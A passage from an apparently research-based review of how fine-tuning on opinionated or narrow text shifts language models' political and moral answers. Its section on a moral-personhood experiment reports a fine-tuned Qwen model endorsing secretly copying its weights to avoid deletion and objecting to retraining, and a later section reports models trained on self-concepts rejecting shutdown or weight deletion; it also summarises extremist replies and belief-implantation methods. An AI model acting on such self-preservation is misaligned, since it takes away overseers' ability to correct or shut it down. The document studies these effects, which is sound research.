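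Other training sets shifted moral answers by different amounts. The music sets had about the same effect as the economics sets, moving answers 0.16 to the right and 0.17 to the left. The business finance sets had about half to two-thirds of that effect, moving them 0.08 to the right and 0.11 to the left. The think-tank sets moved them 0.03 to the right and 0.10 to the left. Training on a position about an unrelated subject can change moral answers, but knowing that the text leans one way isn't enough to predict by how much.

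It is harder to establish what changed in the moral answers. The judge scored answers on signs such as respect for tradition, individual responsibility and collective solutions. An answer about a family quarrel could score further right because it dwelt on duty to parents, even if it gave the same advice as before. The study's tables label this subject "moral foundations", the name of a psychological theory that liberals and conservatives differ in how much weight they give to harm, loyalty, authority and similar concerns. If the questions follow that theory, they are among the moral questions most closely connected to politics. The result is good evidence that the political slant of moral answers can shift, but much weaker evidence about whether the model would now approve of a lie or a broken promise that it had condemned before.

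### Extreme answers

Averages can hide a few alarming replies. Graham and colleagues collected these with two sets of 85 prompts, one about far-right views, such as race science and antisemitism, and one about far-left views, such as support for revolutionary violence. Many of the prompts invite an extreme answer, but some are quite plain.

Some of the fine-tuned models made claims unlike anything in their training answers. When asked what it thinks about Black people, the right-leaning economics model attributed most remaining inequality to differences in skills and preferences, and only a small part to discrimination. A version trained on the same arguments in a chatbot style claimed that genes explain most of the difference in IQ scores between Black and White people. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning economics model answered that serious redistribution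 of power usually needs violence or a credible threat of it. The model trained on a taste for country music repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish power.

GPT-4.1 scored the replies for extremity from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
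| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Personnel advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |

These scores only partly fit the idea of a shifted outlook. The personnel model became more extreme on the left and not on the right, as the idea predicts, and the country music model moved mainly to the right. But the right-leaning economics model scored slightly higher on far-left prompts than on far-right ones, and the model trained on balanced economics matched it on far-right prompts. When Graham and colleagues repeated the far-right test with five replies to each prompt, the right-leaning model scored 0.40, the balanced one 0.29, and the starting model 0.14. Much of the increase seems to come from fine-tuning on economics of any kind, perhaps because it made the model less likely to object to offensive questions.

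The scoring adds to this doubt. The judge rated how firmly a reply resisted the extreme view, and the researchers subtracted that rating from 1. A reply that changed the subject or refused without saying why would score about 0.5. The average can therefore rise because the model argues against bigoted views less often or because it expresses them more often.

Counting only the most extreme replies avoids the problem. Graham and colleagues report that the share of replies with an extremity of at least 0.7 was 0.4% for GPT-4.1. For the think-tank models, it was 24.7% after training on right-leaning text and 5.1% after training on left-leaning text. Missing objections cannot explain an increase of that size, and the training text consisted of policy explainers publicly available on the think tanks' websites.

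### Political questionnaires

Language models wrote the questions and scored the answers for all the open-ended results above, so Graham and colleagues also used questionnaires with questions and scoring rules written by people. One was the Political Compass Test, where negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis. Another was the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education that asks whether users agree with 38 policy statements and compares their answers with the parties' own positions. The models answered the 2021 federal election edition in German.

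| Model | Economic axis | Social axis | Closest German party | Agreement with the AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | −8.4 | −8.1 | Greens (86%) | 24% |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.0 | −9.5 | Die Linke (93%) | 18% |
| Balanced economics | −3.5 | −5.7 | Greens (78%) | 34% |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.0 | −6.6 | Greens (75%) | 34% |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | −9.6 | −8.8 | Die Linke (92%) | 18% |
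| Country music | +3.4 | +6.1 | AfD (89%) | 89% |

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the country music data, a hundred short answers about songs, moved it from close agreement with the German Greens to close agreement with the AfD, the furthest right of the parties compared. The answers were all in English and concerned a largely American cultural divide. Of the study's results, this one comes closest to a change of outlook.

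The economics results are weaker. The models trained on left-leaning and right-leaning answers ended six points apart on the economic axis, so the side taken in the answers clearly mattered. But the model trained on balanced answers ended slightly to the right of the right-leaning one, so the left-leaning answers account for the whole gap when the balanced model is the baseline. On the German questionnaire, right-leaning arguments had some effect of their own. Agreement with the pro-market FDP was 49% before fine-tuning, 55% after balanced economics and 63% after right-leaning economics, although agreement with the AfD was about the same after balanced and right-leaning economics.

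On OpinionQA's American survey questions, agreement with Democrats minus agreement with Republicans fell from +0.05 to +0.01 after training on right-leaning economics text and rose to +0.07 after training on left-leaning economics text. Balanced economics text gave +0.03. The first view predicts this order, but the changes are small. The country music model again changed the most, to −0.06.

In the survey, the effect was concentrated in some topics. The left-leaning and right-leaning economics models differed by 0.24 on a 2020 set of questions about guns, by 0.14 on economic inequality, and by 0.13 on family and relationships. They differed by no more than 0.02 on six of the 15 sets, including those on race, automation and trust in science. This measure cannot change much when voters of both parties give similar answers, which may explain the result for automation but is a less convincing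 explanation for race.

### A second model and a narrower outlook

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiments on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller model whose weights Google has released. Training on right-leaning economics moved its answers an average of only 0.04 to the right (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.06), and training on left-leaning economics moved them 0.09 to the left (0.07 to 0.10). Both shifts are statistically significant. Balanced economics moved Gemma 0.06 to the right, further than right-leaning economics did. On moral reasoning, right-leaning economics moved its answers 0.02 to the right, left-leaning economics 0.09 to the left, and balanced economics 0.05 to the right.

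The two Gemma models in the matched pair still differed, but by about 0.13, compared with about 0.40 for GPT-4.1. On forced choices, the right-leaning answers did have an effect beyond that of balanced economics training. Gemma chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time before fine-tuning, 32% after balanced economics and 21% after right-leaning economics, although an order effect like the one in GPT-4.1 could have exaggerated the last figure. Gemma and GPT-4.1 differ in size and were fine-tuned with different methods, so the cause of Gemma's smaller shifts is uncertain. Longer training and a LoRA adapter with more trainable parameters each increased the shifts.

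A wide shift in one model therefore does not guarantee a wide shift in another. Chen and colleagues also found this when they compared GPT-3.5 with Llama-2-7B. Most of the dramatic results come from models fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, where outside researchers cannot inspect the procedure. The experiments also used models that answer without first reasoning at length, so current systems may respond differently.

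Even in GPT-4.1, the new answers do not always form a single political outlook. Graham and colleagues trained one model on the views of a snobbish lover of classical music. It moved 0.19 to the right on personal relationships, but 0.08 to the left on the environment and 0.10 to the left on politics outside the West. The right-leaning economics model engaged with race science in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories. Graham and colleagues think the models take on specific characters that suit the details of the training text, instead of becoming generally right-wing.

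Graham and colleagues chose their test topics by hand, and they had reason to expect a political pattern on most of the ten ideological ones. A different list might have included more topics that showed no change. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, provides some evidence of this from a separate experiment. Researchers trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, then asked them direct political questions and broader ones about worldview. The shifts were smaller for questions further in meaning from the training conversations, although the training still affected the models' behaviour on a task designed to reveal gender bias.

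## The view that a learned position stays close to its subject

On this view, a model learns a claim together with the words, names and situations that surrounded it in the training texts, and applies it only when a prompt contains something similar. The animal charity's model would condemn cages when a user asks about hens, but would suggest chicken for a wedding menu as readily as before. The wide political shifts that Graham and colleagues measured count against this view, but training on facts and habits, which provides most of the evidence for it, gives quite different results.

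### Cues in the training data

A feature of the training prompts that regularly appears alongside a behaviour can come to trigger it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found such triggers in commercial models. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Something in the form of the question had triggered a habit of correcting the user.

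Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured how closely a learned habit stays tied to its context. They trained 120 copies of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each copy learned one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under one of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). The goblin habit, when learned under "You are a helpful assistant", also appeared under many other prompts, but when learned under some other prompts it rarely spread. The further a system prompt moved the model's internal state from its ordinary assistant state, the more the behaviour was confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The study tested habits rather than opinions, though, and an identical system prompt before every example is a stronger cue than most opinionated writing contains.

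A model may also have learned something that it fails to use. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), identical training on new facts led to different results depending on which forms of request the model had practised earlier. Changing the context afterwards could also enable or prevent retrieval of a fact. So if a model's answers to a distant question stay the same, it may still have learned something relevant that the question did not bring up.

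### Documents about AI systems as moral persons

A small experiment from 2026 tested this view on a moral claim. A researcher described an imaginary 2027 in which a Machine Cognition Consortium had assessed 14 leading AI systems and found that 11 were moral persons, with interests that their operators had to respect. The systems were "long-horizon" agents, which work over long periods and keep a lasting memory. The researcher expanded the description into 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, from trade articles to patent claims, and trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on them three times, for a total of about 23 million tokens.

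The claim has a factual part (a research body reached this finding) and a moral part (the finding is right, and people should act on it). A model could learn the factual part without adopting the moral one.

To check how well the model had learned the claim, the researcher borrowed tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). *Believe It or Not* defines belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim functions like something the model learned in pretraining. Its three parts are whether the model uses the claim in related contexts, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and challenge, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements. The moral personhood study used eight tests, all on the first two parts. The table explains them, with some examples based on Slocum and colleagues' false claim that cakes bake at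 450°F instead of 350°F.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Open question | Answer a neutral question about the claim |
| Two options | Choose between an answer that fits the claim and one that fits its rival |
| Two accounts | Read a full description of each version and pick the true one |
| Related task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Consequences | Describe temperature safety rules for a commercial bakery |
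| Estimate | Work out a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment |
| Warning | Answer after a message that its recent training included something false |
| Debate | Keep to its answer for four turns while another model argues against it |

A judge model decides which version each answer fits, and the score leaves out ambiguous answers:

score = answers that fit the claim ÷ (answers that fit the claim + answers that fit its rival)

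A score of 1 means that every clear answer fitted the claim. For the rival version, the researcher invented a 2027 in which the same consortium decided that AI systems were not moral persons. The starting model scored close to 0 on most tests and around 0.5 on some. The fine-tuned model scored highly, and the starting model generally did too when its prompt included the description.

These scores show that the model could use and defend the claim, but they are weaker evidence that the claim affected its answers broadly, because many of the test questions contained the term "long-horizon" even when they didn't mention moral status. One was about the legal issues facing a start-up that planned to offer long-horizon agents in 2029.

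### Sympathy for an AI thief

The researcher then tested the model's moral judgement on a story set in 2028. In the story, an AI agent steals from its user's bitcoin wallet. When caught, it protests that it deserved the money for degrading, unpaid work on clickbait. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten questions about the case and five variants of each. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each of the model's 50 answers sympathised more with the human, with the AI, or with neither.

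Almost none of the starting model's answers sided with the AI, but 38% did after fine-tuning. Putting the description in the starting model's prompt had a much stronger effect. The researcher's best guess is that most of the questions contained neither the date nor the term "long-horizon", so they gave the fine-tuned model few cues connecting them to the consortium. The prompted model's input included the whole account regardless of the question. Even so, the rise to 38% is large for questions that mostly lacked those cues, and comparing the questions with and without them would test the guess directly.

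The prompted model's sympathy may also have been shallower. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B and found that prompting worked well on related tasks but often failed once someone challenged the claim. Most claims learned from documents survived such challenges, except those that contradicted basic knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports a similar weakness in Qwen3-8B. In one test, 30% of the untrained model's replies went along with a false fact from its prompt, but only 8% of all replies did so without naming the prompt as the source. A model that sympathises with an AI because its prompt describes AI systems as persons may just be accepting the premise.

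### One interview and six workplace scenarios

For a harder test, the researcher used Petri, an auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 5 acted out scenarios with the model being tested, in conversations of up to 30 turns, and Claude Opus 5 scored the transcripts, mostly for bad conduct such as deception. The researcher ran the fine-tuned model through each scenario five times. Some runs of the starting model failed, often leaving four per scenario for comparison.

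| Scenario | What the model could do | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about AI welfare | Give its views | Large |
| Confidential evidence that an experiment may harm AI systems | Leak it to a journalist or activist | Worse scores, mostly for invented tool use |
| Notice of its own shutdown during a data task | Interfere with the shutdown script | Little |
| Emails revealing the affair of an executive who plans to shut it down | Blackmail the executive | Little |
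| Order to delete an AI service that has expressed a wish to continue | Secretly save it or falsify the record | Little |
| An AI system asks for payment for degrading work | Send money without authority | Little |
| A human and an AI need the same scarce resource | Favour the AI | Little |

In the interview, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person. It endorsed secretly copying its weights to another server to avoid deletion, and it objected to any training that would remove this tendency, although it would resist only through argument and negotiation. It rejected disabling a shutdown mechanism, which it described as undermining the operator's control. The consortium's findings included none of this, since they covered 11 systems from 2027 but not Qwen.

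The interview scores exaggerate the change in the model's moral views. The judge had no information about the training, so it marked the model down in every run for citing a consortium that does not exist. When the interviewer challenged the model on this, it sometimes admitted to inventing the consortium and sometimes insisted that it was real. But confusion about the consortium cannot explain the model's answers about copying its own weights.

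Cues may have affected the fine-tuned model's answers in a separate conversation. The model raised no moral objection when a user told it about deleting an annoying language model. When the user added that the annoying model was a long-horizon agent, the fine-tuned model discussed the 2027 assessment in its written reasoning and considered whether deletion might resemble ending a person's life.

The researcher suggests that the model learned fairly specific associations but not their wider implications. In an extreme version of this reading, the model has stored the claim but cannot retrieve it without a cue such as "2027" or "long-horizon". The shutdown and blackmail scenarios were standard ones from the tool. The blackmail scenario displayed the actual date, which may have placed it outside the imagined future.

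The unchanged workplace behaviour has at least two other possible explanations. The model may have applied the claim correctly, since an ordinary office system is not one of the agents that the consortium assessed. However, the model extended the claim to itself in the interview, which counts against this explanation. Alternatively, the scores may have missed a real change. They mainly recorded misconduct, so a model that now cared about the AI system but raised its concern through proper channels could have scored the same as one that did not care.

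There were also only five runs per scenario, so a fine-tuned model that took some drastic action one time in five would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of never taking it in a given scenario. The researcher lists other limits too. The theft story gave the human and the AI unequal roles, the money ran out before an audit of the prompted model, and the training set was smaller than the one Slocum and colleagues used, with no ordinary web text mixed in.

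### Other claims that stayed near their subject

The second experiment in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* showed the same pattern with more familiar moral subjects. Researchers trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models' attitudes changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. In the animal charity's case, the model would express different opinions about farming but still help farmers in the same way.

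*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested whether training on a false claim changes related factual beliefs. It used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. In Llama-3 8B, training on false baking advice raised the estimated probability of the trained claim by 0.38 but barely changed the estimate for related statements (−0.02). By contrast, training on a claim that mathematical results depend on location raised the estimate for related statements by 0.16. In a 3B version of the model, estimates for related statements rose after all three training sets, but those for unrelated statements changed as well. Each claim had only 20 related statements, and some followed from it quite loosely, such as the statement that a newly discovered dwarf planet would lead schools to update their science curricula.

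### Training a model on claims about itself

Experiments on self-description give a different result. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious. Hao and Ho (2026) report in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that a variety of models then showed connected preferences about shutdown, deletion of their weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy. Claiming to be conscious does not entail disliking monitoring, so these preferences went beyond what the models had learned to say.

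Hao and Ho's own experiment changed what the word "I" refers to for a model. They wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers: the model is its file of weights, its current running process, its whole family of versions, its goal, or its preferences. The dialogues also defined when that self persists and when it ends. For example, a model trained to identify with its weights learned that it ends when no copy of those weights exists. Hao and Ho removed any statement or hint of a desire, intention or value judgement, including any suggestion that ending is bad, and had Claude Opus 5 check every dialogue.

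Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on each set, 25 versions in all. In one test, a maintainer proposed to end one of the five things, and the model had to approve or reject the plan. In another, the model ranked what to carry over to a second deployment. Here, conversation history stood in for the running process, and an archive of old versions stood in for the family. They collected 64 answers per scenario from each version. The table gives the changes from the starting models, in percentage points, for the thing each version had learned to call itself.

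| The model learned that it is its... | Rejects ending it | Ranks it first to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +74 |
| Running process | +52 | +45 |
| Family of versions | +27 | +55 |
| Goal | +8 | +46 |
| Preferences | +24 | +4 |

A neutral description therefore produced preferences that no training dialogue contained, but those preferences stayed close to the description. The models did not become more protective in general. When the plan was to end one of the other four things, the rejection rate fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. The models trained to identify with their weights accepted replacement by an identical copy 74% of the time but by an unrelated system only 18% of the time, which fits the definition they had learned. On breadth, the experiment supports the view that learning stays near its subject.

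### Why the results differ

The moral personhood documents described other systems. To act on them during a task, Qwen would have had to infer that the AI it encountered resembled those systems, that its interests therefore counted, and that they mattered enough to override an instruction. A statement about "I" needs fewer steps, and any reply may cue it, because the assistant is always the speaker.

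*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* offers a partial test with the same model. The researchers wrote about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 believes some false claim and giving the truth. After training, the model repeated the harmless errors moderately often, usually more when a system prompt named it Qwen than when the prompt named it Claude or there was no system prompt. It repeated harmful errors much less often. Documents about a model can change its answers without any example replies, but the change here was limited and depended largely on the name in the system prompt. The researchers caution that the model may have read the name as an instruction to play a part.

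Format is a less convincing explanation. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training on political conversations influenced a practical task while training on documents did not, but the conversations and documents also covered different subjects. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, training on chats gave Gemini 3 Flash traits that lasted in unfamiliar settings. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report that documents improved a model's reasoning about animal welfare more than instruction tuning did. Slocum and colleagues found that chats implanted facts as well as documents did when training covered both the user's and the assistant's words. Chats worked less well when training covered only the assistant's words, which is the usual practice.

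The details of the format may matter more. Slocum and colleagues put a short tag before each document, which taught the model to mention the implanted fact mainly after that tag and less often elsewhere. Hao and Ho's dialogues had no system prompt, so they trained the model in its ordinary assistant state. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained this way would apply what it learned across many contexts.

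Model size explains little. Hao and Ho tested five models, two of them with about 30 billion parameters, close to the size of Qwen3-32B, and 13 of the study's 15 main measures rose in all five. Slocum and colleagues tested models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned implanted facts at least as well as smaller ones.

The studies differed most in their tests. Hao and Ho named what the model had learned to call itself, ruled out any practical reason to prefer one option, and asked for a choice. The workplace scenarios gave the model a job to do without pointing out the moral question it raised. Document training can affect practical tasks, since Slocum and colleagues' models wrote the false baking temperature into their code. But code for an oven needs a temperature, whereas a model can delete an AI service without considering whether the service is a person. Slocum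 and colleagues also tested only facts, and they name beliefs about values as a gap in their work. Testing Hao and Ho's models on the workplace scenarios, and the moral personhood model on Hao and Ho's forced choices, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests.

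## The view that fine-tuning disturbs answers without transferring a position

On this view, almost any further training makes a model's answers less stable, and on a fragile test this instability looks like a change of opinion. If the animal charity's model gave new answers about prisons, a sceptic would expect a model trained on film reviews or algebra to do so too.

If fine-tuning makes a model's answers more variable, their average score drifts toward the middle of the scale. Most starting models lean left on American political questions, so this drift moves them to the right. A rightward shift after training on right-leaning text is therefore weak evidence that the training transferred a position, unless training on neutral text produces a smaller shift. Greater variability is a much poorer explanation when training on left-leaning text moves a left-leaning model further left, because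 that shift is away from the middle.

### Neutral data and the Political Compass

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of political and neutral training data on four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each of eight datasets.

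| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | Film reviews | News articles labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General chat | US voters talking to language models about politics |
| Answering questions | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | Political news |

Each copy and each starting model answered the Political Compass statements under ten prompt wordings and eight combinations of text-generation settings, which gave 2,693 complete tests. The generation settings hardly affected the scores, but prompt wording and fine-tuning often changed them.

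Neutral data shifted the scores about as often as political data. By the study's count, scores on the social axis changed significantly in 15 of 16 cases after neutral training and in 13 of 16 after political training. Scores on the economic axis did so in 11 of 16 cases after each. Some of these changes were large. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral 4.3 points along the 20-point economic axis, and training on summaries of political news moved it 2.4 points in the same direction.

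Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and question whether tests such as the Political Compass Test measure political bias in models at all. Their results are a good reason to distrust any shift on that test reported without a neutral control.

They also conclude that political and neutral data do not lead to different shifts, but results in their appendix count against this. They based the conclusion on how often scores changed, which ignores the direction and size of the changes. When they compared the two kinds of copy directly, the social scores differed significantly in at least 13 of the 16 cases. General chat moved Llama 3's social score 0.8 points in one direction, while political conversations moved it 1.5 points in the other. The tests also make results look significant too easily, because the generation settings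 barely matter and the eight tests of a copy under one wording are therefore close to one test repeated eight times.

The study has no matched pair of left-leaning and right-leaning training sets. The news articles came from all sides, and only the voters' conversations had an obvious slant, since they reduced support for the right. The experiment shows that training on non-political text can move the score, but it can't show whether a one-sided position would transfer.

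### Coastal and southern sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Every training example asked for the model's favourite sports team and gave only a name as the answer, such as "Clemson football". One copy was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative.

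Terry registered nine test questions in advance. The model had to rate its support for gay marriage, abortion, the right to bear arms, the two main parties and similar matters from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of its most likely replies. On eight of the nine questions, the starting model put more than 95% of its probability on a single digit.

Both trained copies spread their probability over more digits than the starting model did, and the spreads were similar on most questions. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the starting model almost always chose 9. Both often gave ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, a 0 instead of a 5. They became more favourable to both gun rights, a conservative position, and abortion, a liberal one.

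Terry then asked the copies to explain their most unusual ratings and collected 50 explanations of each. Some explanations defended the rating, but many did not. After a rating of 1 for gay marriage, one reply called marriage equality a basic human right and another said the answer should have been 9. One explanation of an abortion rating was a nonsensical remark about taco ingredients.

Terry suggests that the copies may have lost some of their coherence, or may have learned to express opinions, which the starting model usually denied having. Another possible explanation is the training data. Each copy was trained on about a hundred different answers to the same question, which it could fit only by spreading probability over many names. This tendency may have carried over to the ratings.

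The experiment is a good example of disturbance without transfer, but it is weak evidence about opinionated writing, because a team's name contains no argument and only a faint hint of the speaker's politics. Music is an equally unpolitical subject, but the music answers that Graham and colleagues used give reasons and have a recognisable voice. Fine-tuning on the two sets of answers moved GPT-4.1 in opposite directions.

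Fine-tuning on the music sets also moved copies of the much smaller Gemma-3 12B in opposite political directions, so the contrast with the sports result isn't limited to GPT-4.1. In open answers, the country set moved Gemma 0.04 to the right and the pop, indie and hip-hop set moved it 0.02 to the left, both small but statistically significant shifts. On forced choices, the starting model picked the left-leaning option 39% of the time, compared with 12% for the country copy and 54% for the other copy. The order of the options may have exaggerated the country copy's result.

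### Training on inverted moral norms

Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias*, tested everyday ethics instead of politics. They started from about 12,000 norms written by American crowd workers, such as that people should not neglect children. The models completed sentences like "It is ___ to neglect children", with up to nine wordings for each norm. The researchers separately added up the probabilities of approving and disapproving words, and took the larger total as the model's answer. Across 15 models, the answers agreed with the crowd workers 77.5% of the time.

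The researchers then trained each model separately on four tasks. Two were to classify actions in short stories as moral or immoral, one with the original norms and one with inverted norms, such as "you should park illegally". The third was to recognise hateful tweets, and the fourth was to judge whether an everyday scene continued plausibly. The table shows how often the models agreed with the original norms, in per cent.

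| Model | Before | Original norms | Inverted norms | Hateful tweets | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 91.4 | 89.1 | 87.4 | 81.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 78.5 | 80.1 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 86.8 | 86.2 | 34.1 | 67.0 | 57.5 |
| Average of 15 models | 77.5 | 82.7 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 66.5 |

After training on the inverted norms, RoBERTa and two multilingual models agreed with the original norms more often than before. Kiehne and colleagues suspect that because an inverted norm may differ from the original by only one word, a model can learn from the shared words and ignore the reversal. A model could also do well at the task without adopting the inverted norms. ALBERT classified 92.6% of the inverted cases correctly and still agreed with the original norms 80.2% of the time.

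The everyday scenes provide stronger evidence of general disturbance. Fine-tuning on them lowered average agreement by 11 points even though they take no moral position, compared with 13.7 points for the inverted norms. Training on hateful tweets slightly lowered agreement on all seven topics examined, including faithfulness in relationships, which has little to do with hatred of women or immigrants.

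The models also contradicted themselves more after fine-tuning. On average, two wordings of the same norm produced opposite verdicts 21% of the time before fine-tuning, 25% after training on the everyday scenes, and 27% after training on the inverted norms. For one pair of wordings, GPT-Neo-2.7B trained on the inverted norms gave opposite verdicts in 77% of cases.

The position in the training data still mattered, as average agreement was 19 points higher after training on the original norms than on the inverted ones. GPT-2-large fell to 34%, well below the 50% that random verdicts would produce. It may have adopted many of the inverted norms, although a model that gave nearly every action the same verdict could also score that low.

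The study is of limited use for understanding current systems because its largest model had 7 billion parameters and none of its models was a chat assistant. The test also used the same norms as the stories, or their opposites, so comparing the original and inverted norms shows how well a model adopts a position on the subject of the stories, but not whether that position would change its answers to other moral questions.

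### Test prompts that ask for a side

The two studies of transfer between partisan topics have a different weakness, which is visible in their appendices. Chen and colleagues tested models with a prompt that asked for "a distinct political ideology". Neutral answers were allowed, but on most topics Llama-2-7B hardly ever gave one, even before fine-tuning. The prompt also asked for a position on an issue "of your choice", which may have led the model to stray from the question in some answers.

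The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used is more of a problem. They asked the model for "a leaning perspective" without naming a side, and told it to make sure that an evaluator could infer the leaning. The wording closely matches the prompt Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 to write the training answers, but without the words for left and right. Zhang and colleagues put the same request before the Political Compass and IDRlabs statements, so these questionnaires did not provide an independent check. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, could label answers only as left or right.

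Both studies therefore measured which side a model takes when told to take one. Suppose a model normally answers questions about guns by presenting both sides. Fine-tuning might change only the side it picks when told to choose. Its test score could then move from one end of the scale to the other, while people who asked it ordinary questions would notice almost nothing.

Because the judge has only two labels, answers that became random would score close to zero. Zhang and colleagues' four starting models leaned left on almost every topic, so this would look like a shift to the right. Their main results on transfer come from right-leaning training, and increased randomness could account for part of those shifts.

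Loosening explains Chen and colleagues' results much less well. They trained models to lean left and to lean right, and the answers became more one-sided in both cases, whereas loosening would have made them more mixed. Before fine-tuning, 60% of GPT-3.5's answers about immigration leaned left and 30% leaned right. After left-leaning training on guns, the economy, gender or race, between 90% and 97% leaned left. After right-leaning training on the same topics, between 81% and 84% leaned right.

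Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general collection of 52,000 instructions and replies, and this alone moved the model to the left. They suspect Alpaca contains some political content. Adding 1,000 partisan answers about gender to the full collection still moved the model's answers on other topics in the same partisan direction. So positions do transfer, but the main test covers only answers to a prompt that requests a political position. It can't show that the models would volunteer the same positions in ordinary conversation.

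### What opposite training sets rule out

Graham and colleagues' experiments avoid most of these problems, because their open questions did not ask the model to take a side and they used a balanced economics set as a control. In both the open answers and the forced choices, the copies of GPT-4.1 trained on left-leaning and right-leaning answers ended up on opposite sides of the copy trained on balanced answers. A general disturbance would have affected all three copies in much the same way.

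The forced choices also measure loosening directly. Graham and colleagues counted the items on which the model's usual choice depended on the order of the options. A model with settled answers should rarely change its choice when the options are reordered.

| GPT-4.1 | Items on which the order changed the choice |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18% |
| After balanced economics | 14% |
| After left-leaning economics | 4% |
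| After right-leaning economics | 40% |

Two of the three copies became more consistent than the starting model, so fine-tuning did not in itself make the answers less consistent. The right-leaning copy became less consistent, probably because training pushed a left-leaning model toward the middle on many items and left it with no firm preference. Part of its rightward shift is therefore indecision, which the average over both orders hides.

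The sceptical view explains more of Gemma's results. Training on right-leaning economics moved its open answers only 0.04 to the right, less than training on balanced economics did. Training on accurate food-safety advice, which has no political side, moved them 0.03 to the right. The rightward shift in open answers is therefore no evidence that a right-leaning position transferred. The leftward shift of 0.09 after training on left-leaning economics is better evidence of transfer, because both neutral datasets moved Gemma's answers to the right.

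The same reasoning weakens some of the results for GPT-4.1. The model moved right on the Political Compass Test after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics text, but this is poor evidence of transfer because balanced economics text moved it slightly further right. The reasoning does not weaken the evidence from the copy trained on left-leaning text, which moved left, or from the 13-point gap on the economic axis between the two copies trained on music text.

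Disturbance can likewise explain only some of the results on moral questions. In the forced choices, fine-tuning on right-leaning answers to economics questions lowered the share of left-leaning moral answers, but most of that fall also appeared after fine-tuning on balanced answers. Fine-tuning on left-leaning answers raised the share, although balanced answers to the same economics questions lowered it. Disturbance cannot explain that rise, which is the best evidence from this test that a political position can carry over to moral answers.

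## Whether the arguments or the manner of writing carry the position

A model fine-tuned on articles against keeping hens in cages could learn their conclusion, their reasons, their tone or their attempt to persuade, and the animal charity would need to know which. If the tone changes the model's answers on other subjects, the charity's editors could reduce these side effects by rewriting the articles in plainer prose, but that would make little difference if the reasons cause the change. The matched economics sets can't settle this, because their right-leaning and left-leaning answers share a dry prose style but differ in both conclusions and reasons.

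### Conclusions that the text leaves unstated

A model can adopt a conclusion that its training text rarely states. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the standpoint of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Words that name the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

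The researchers trained ten open-weight models on these reactions and tested them with a questionnaire that offers six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On parts of the questionnaire that differ from the training replies, such as those asking how the speaker copes or explains what happened, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time, compared with 17% before training. The training also changed how the models handled other tasks. For example, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

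The study also shows how much the presentation of a text matters, although it concerns beliefs about oneself rather than moral positions. Wu and colleagues put the same sentences into four formats. The table gives the percentage-point rise in how often each model chose the trained belief on the untrained parts of the questionnaire.

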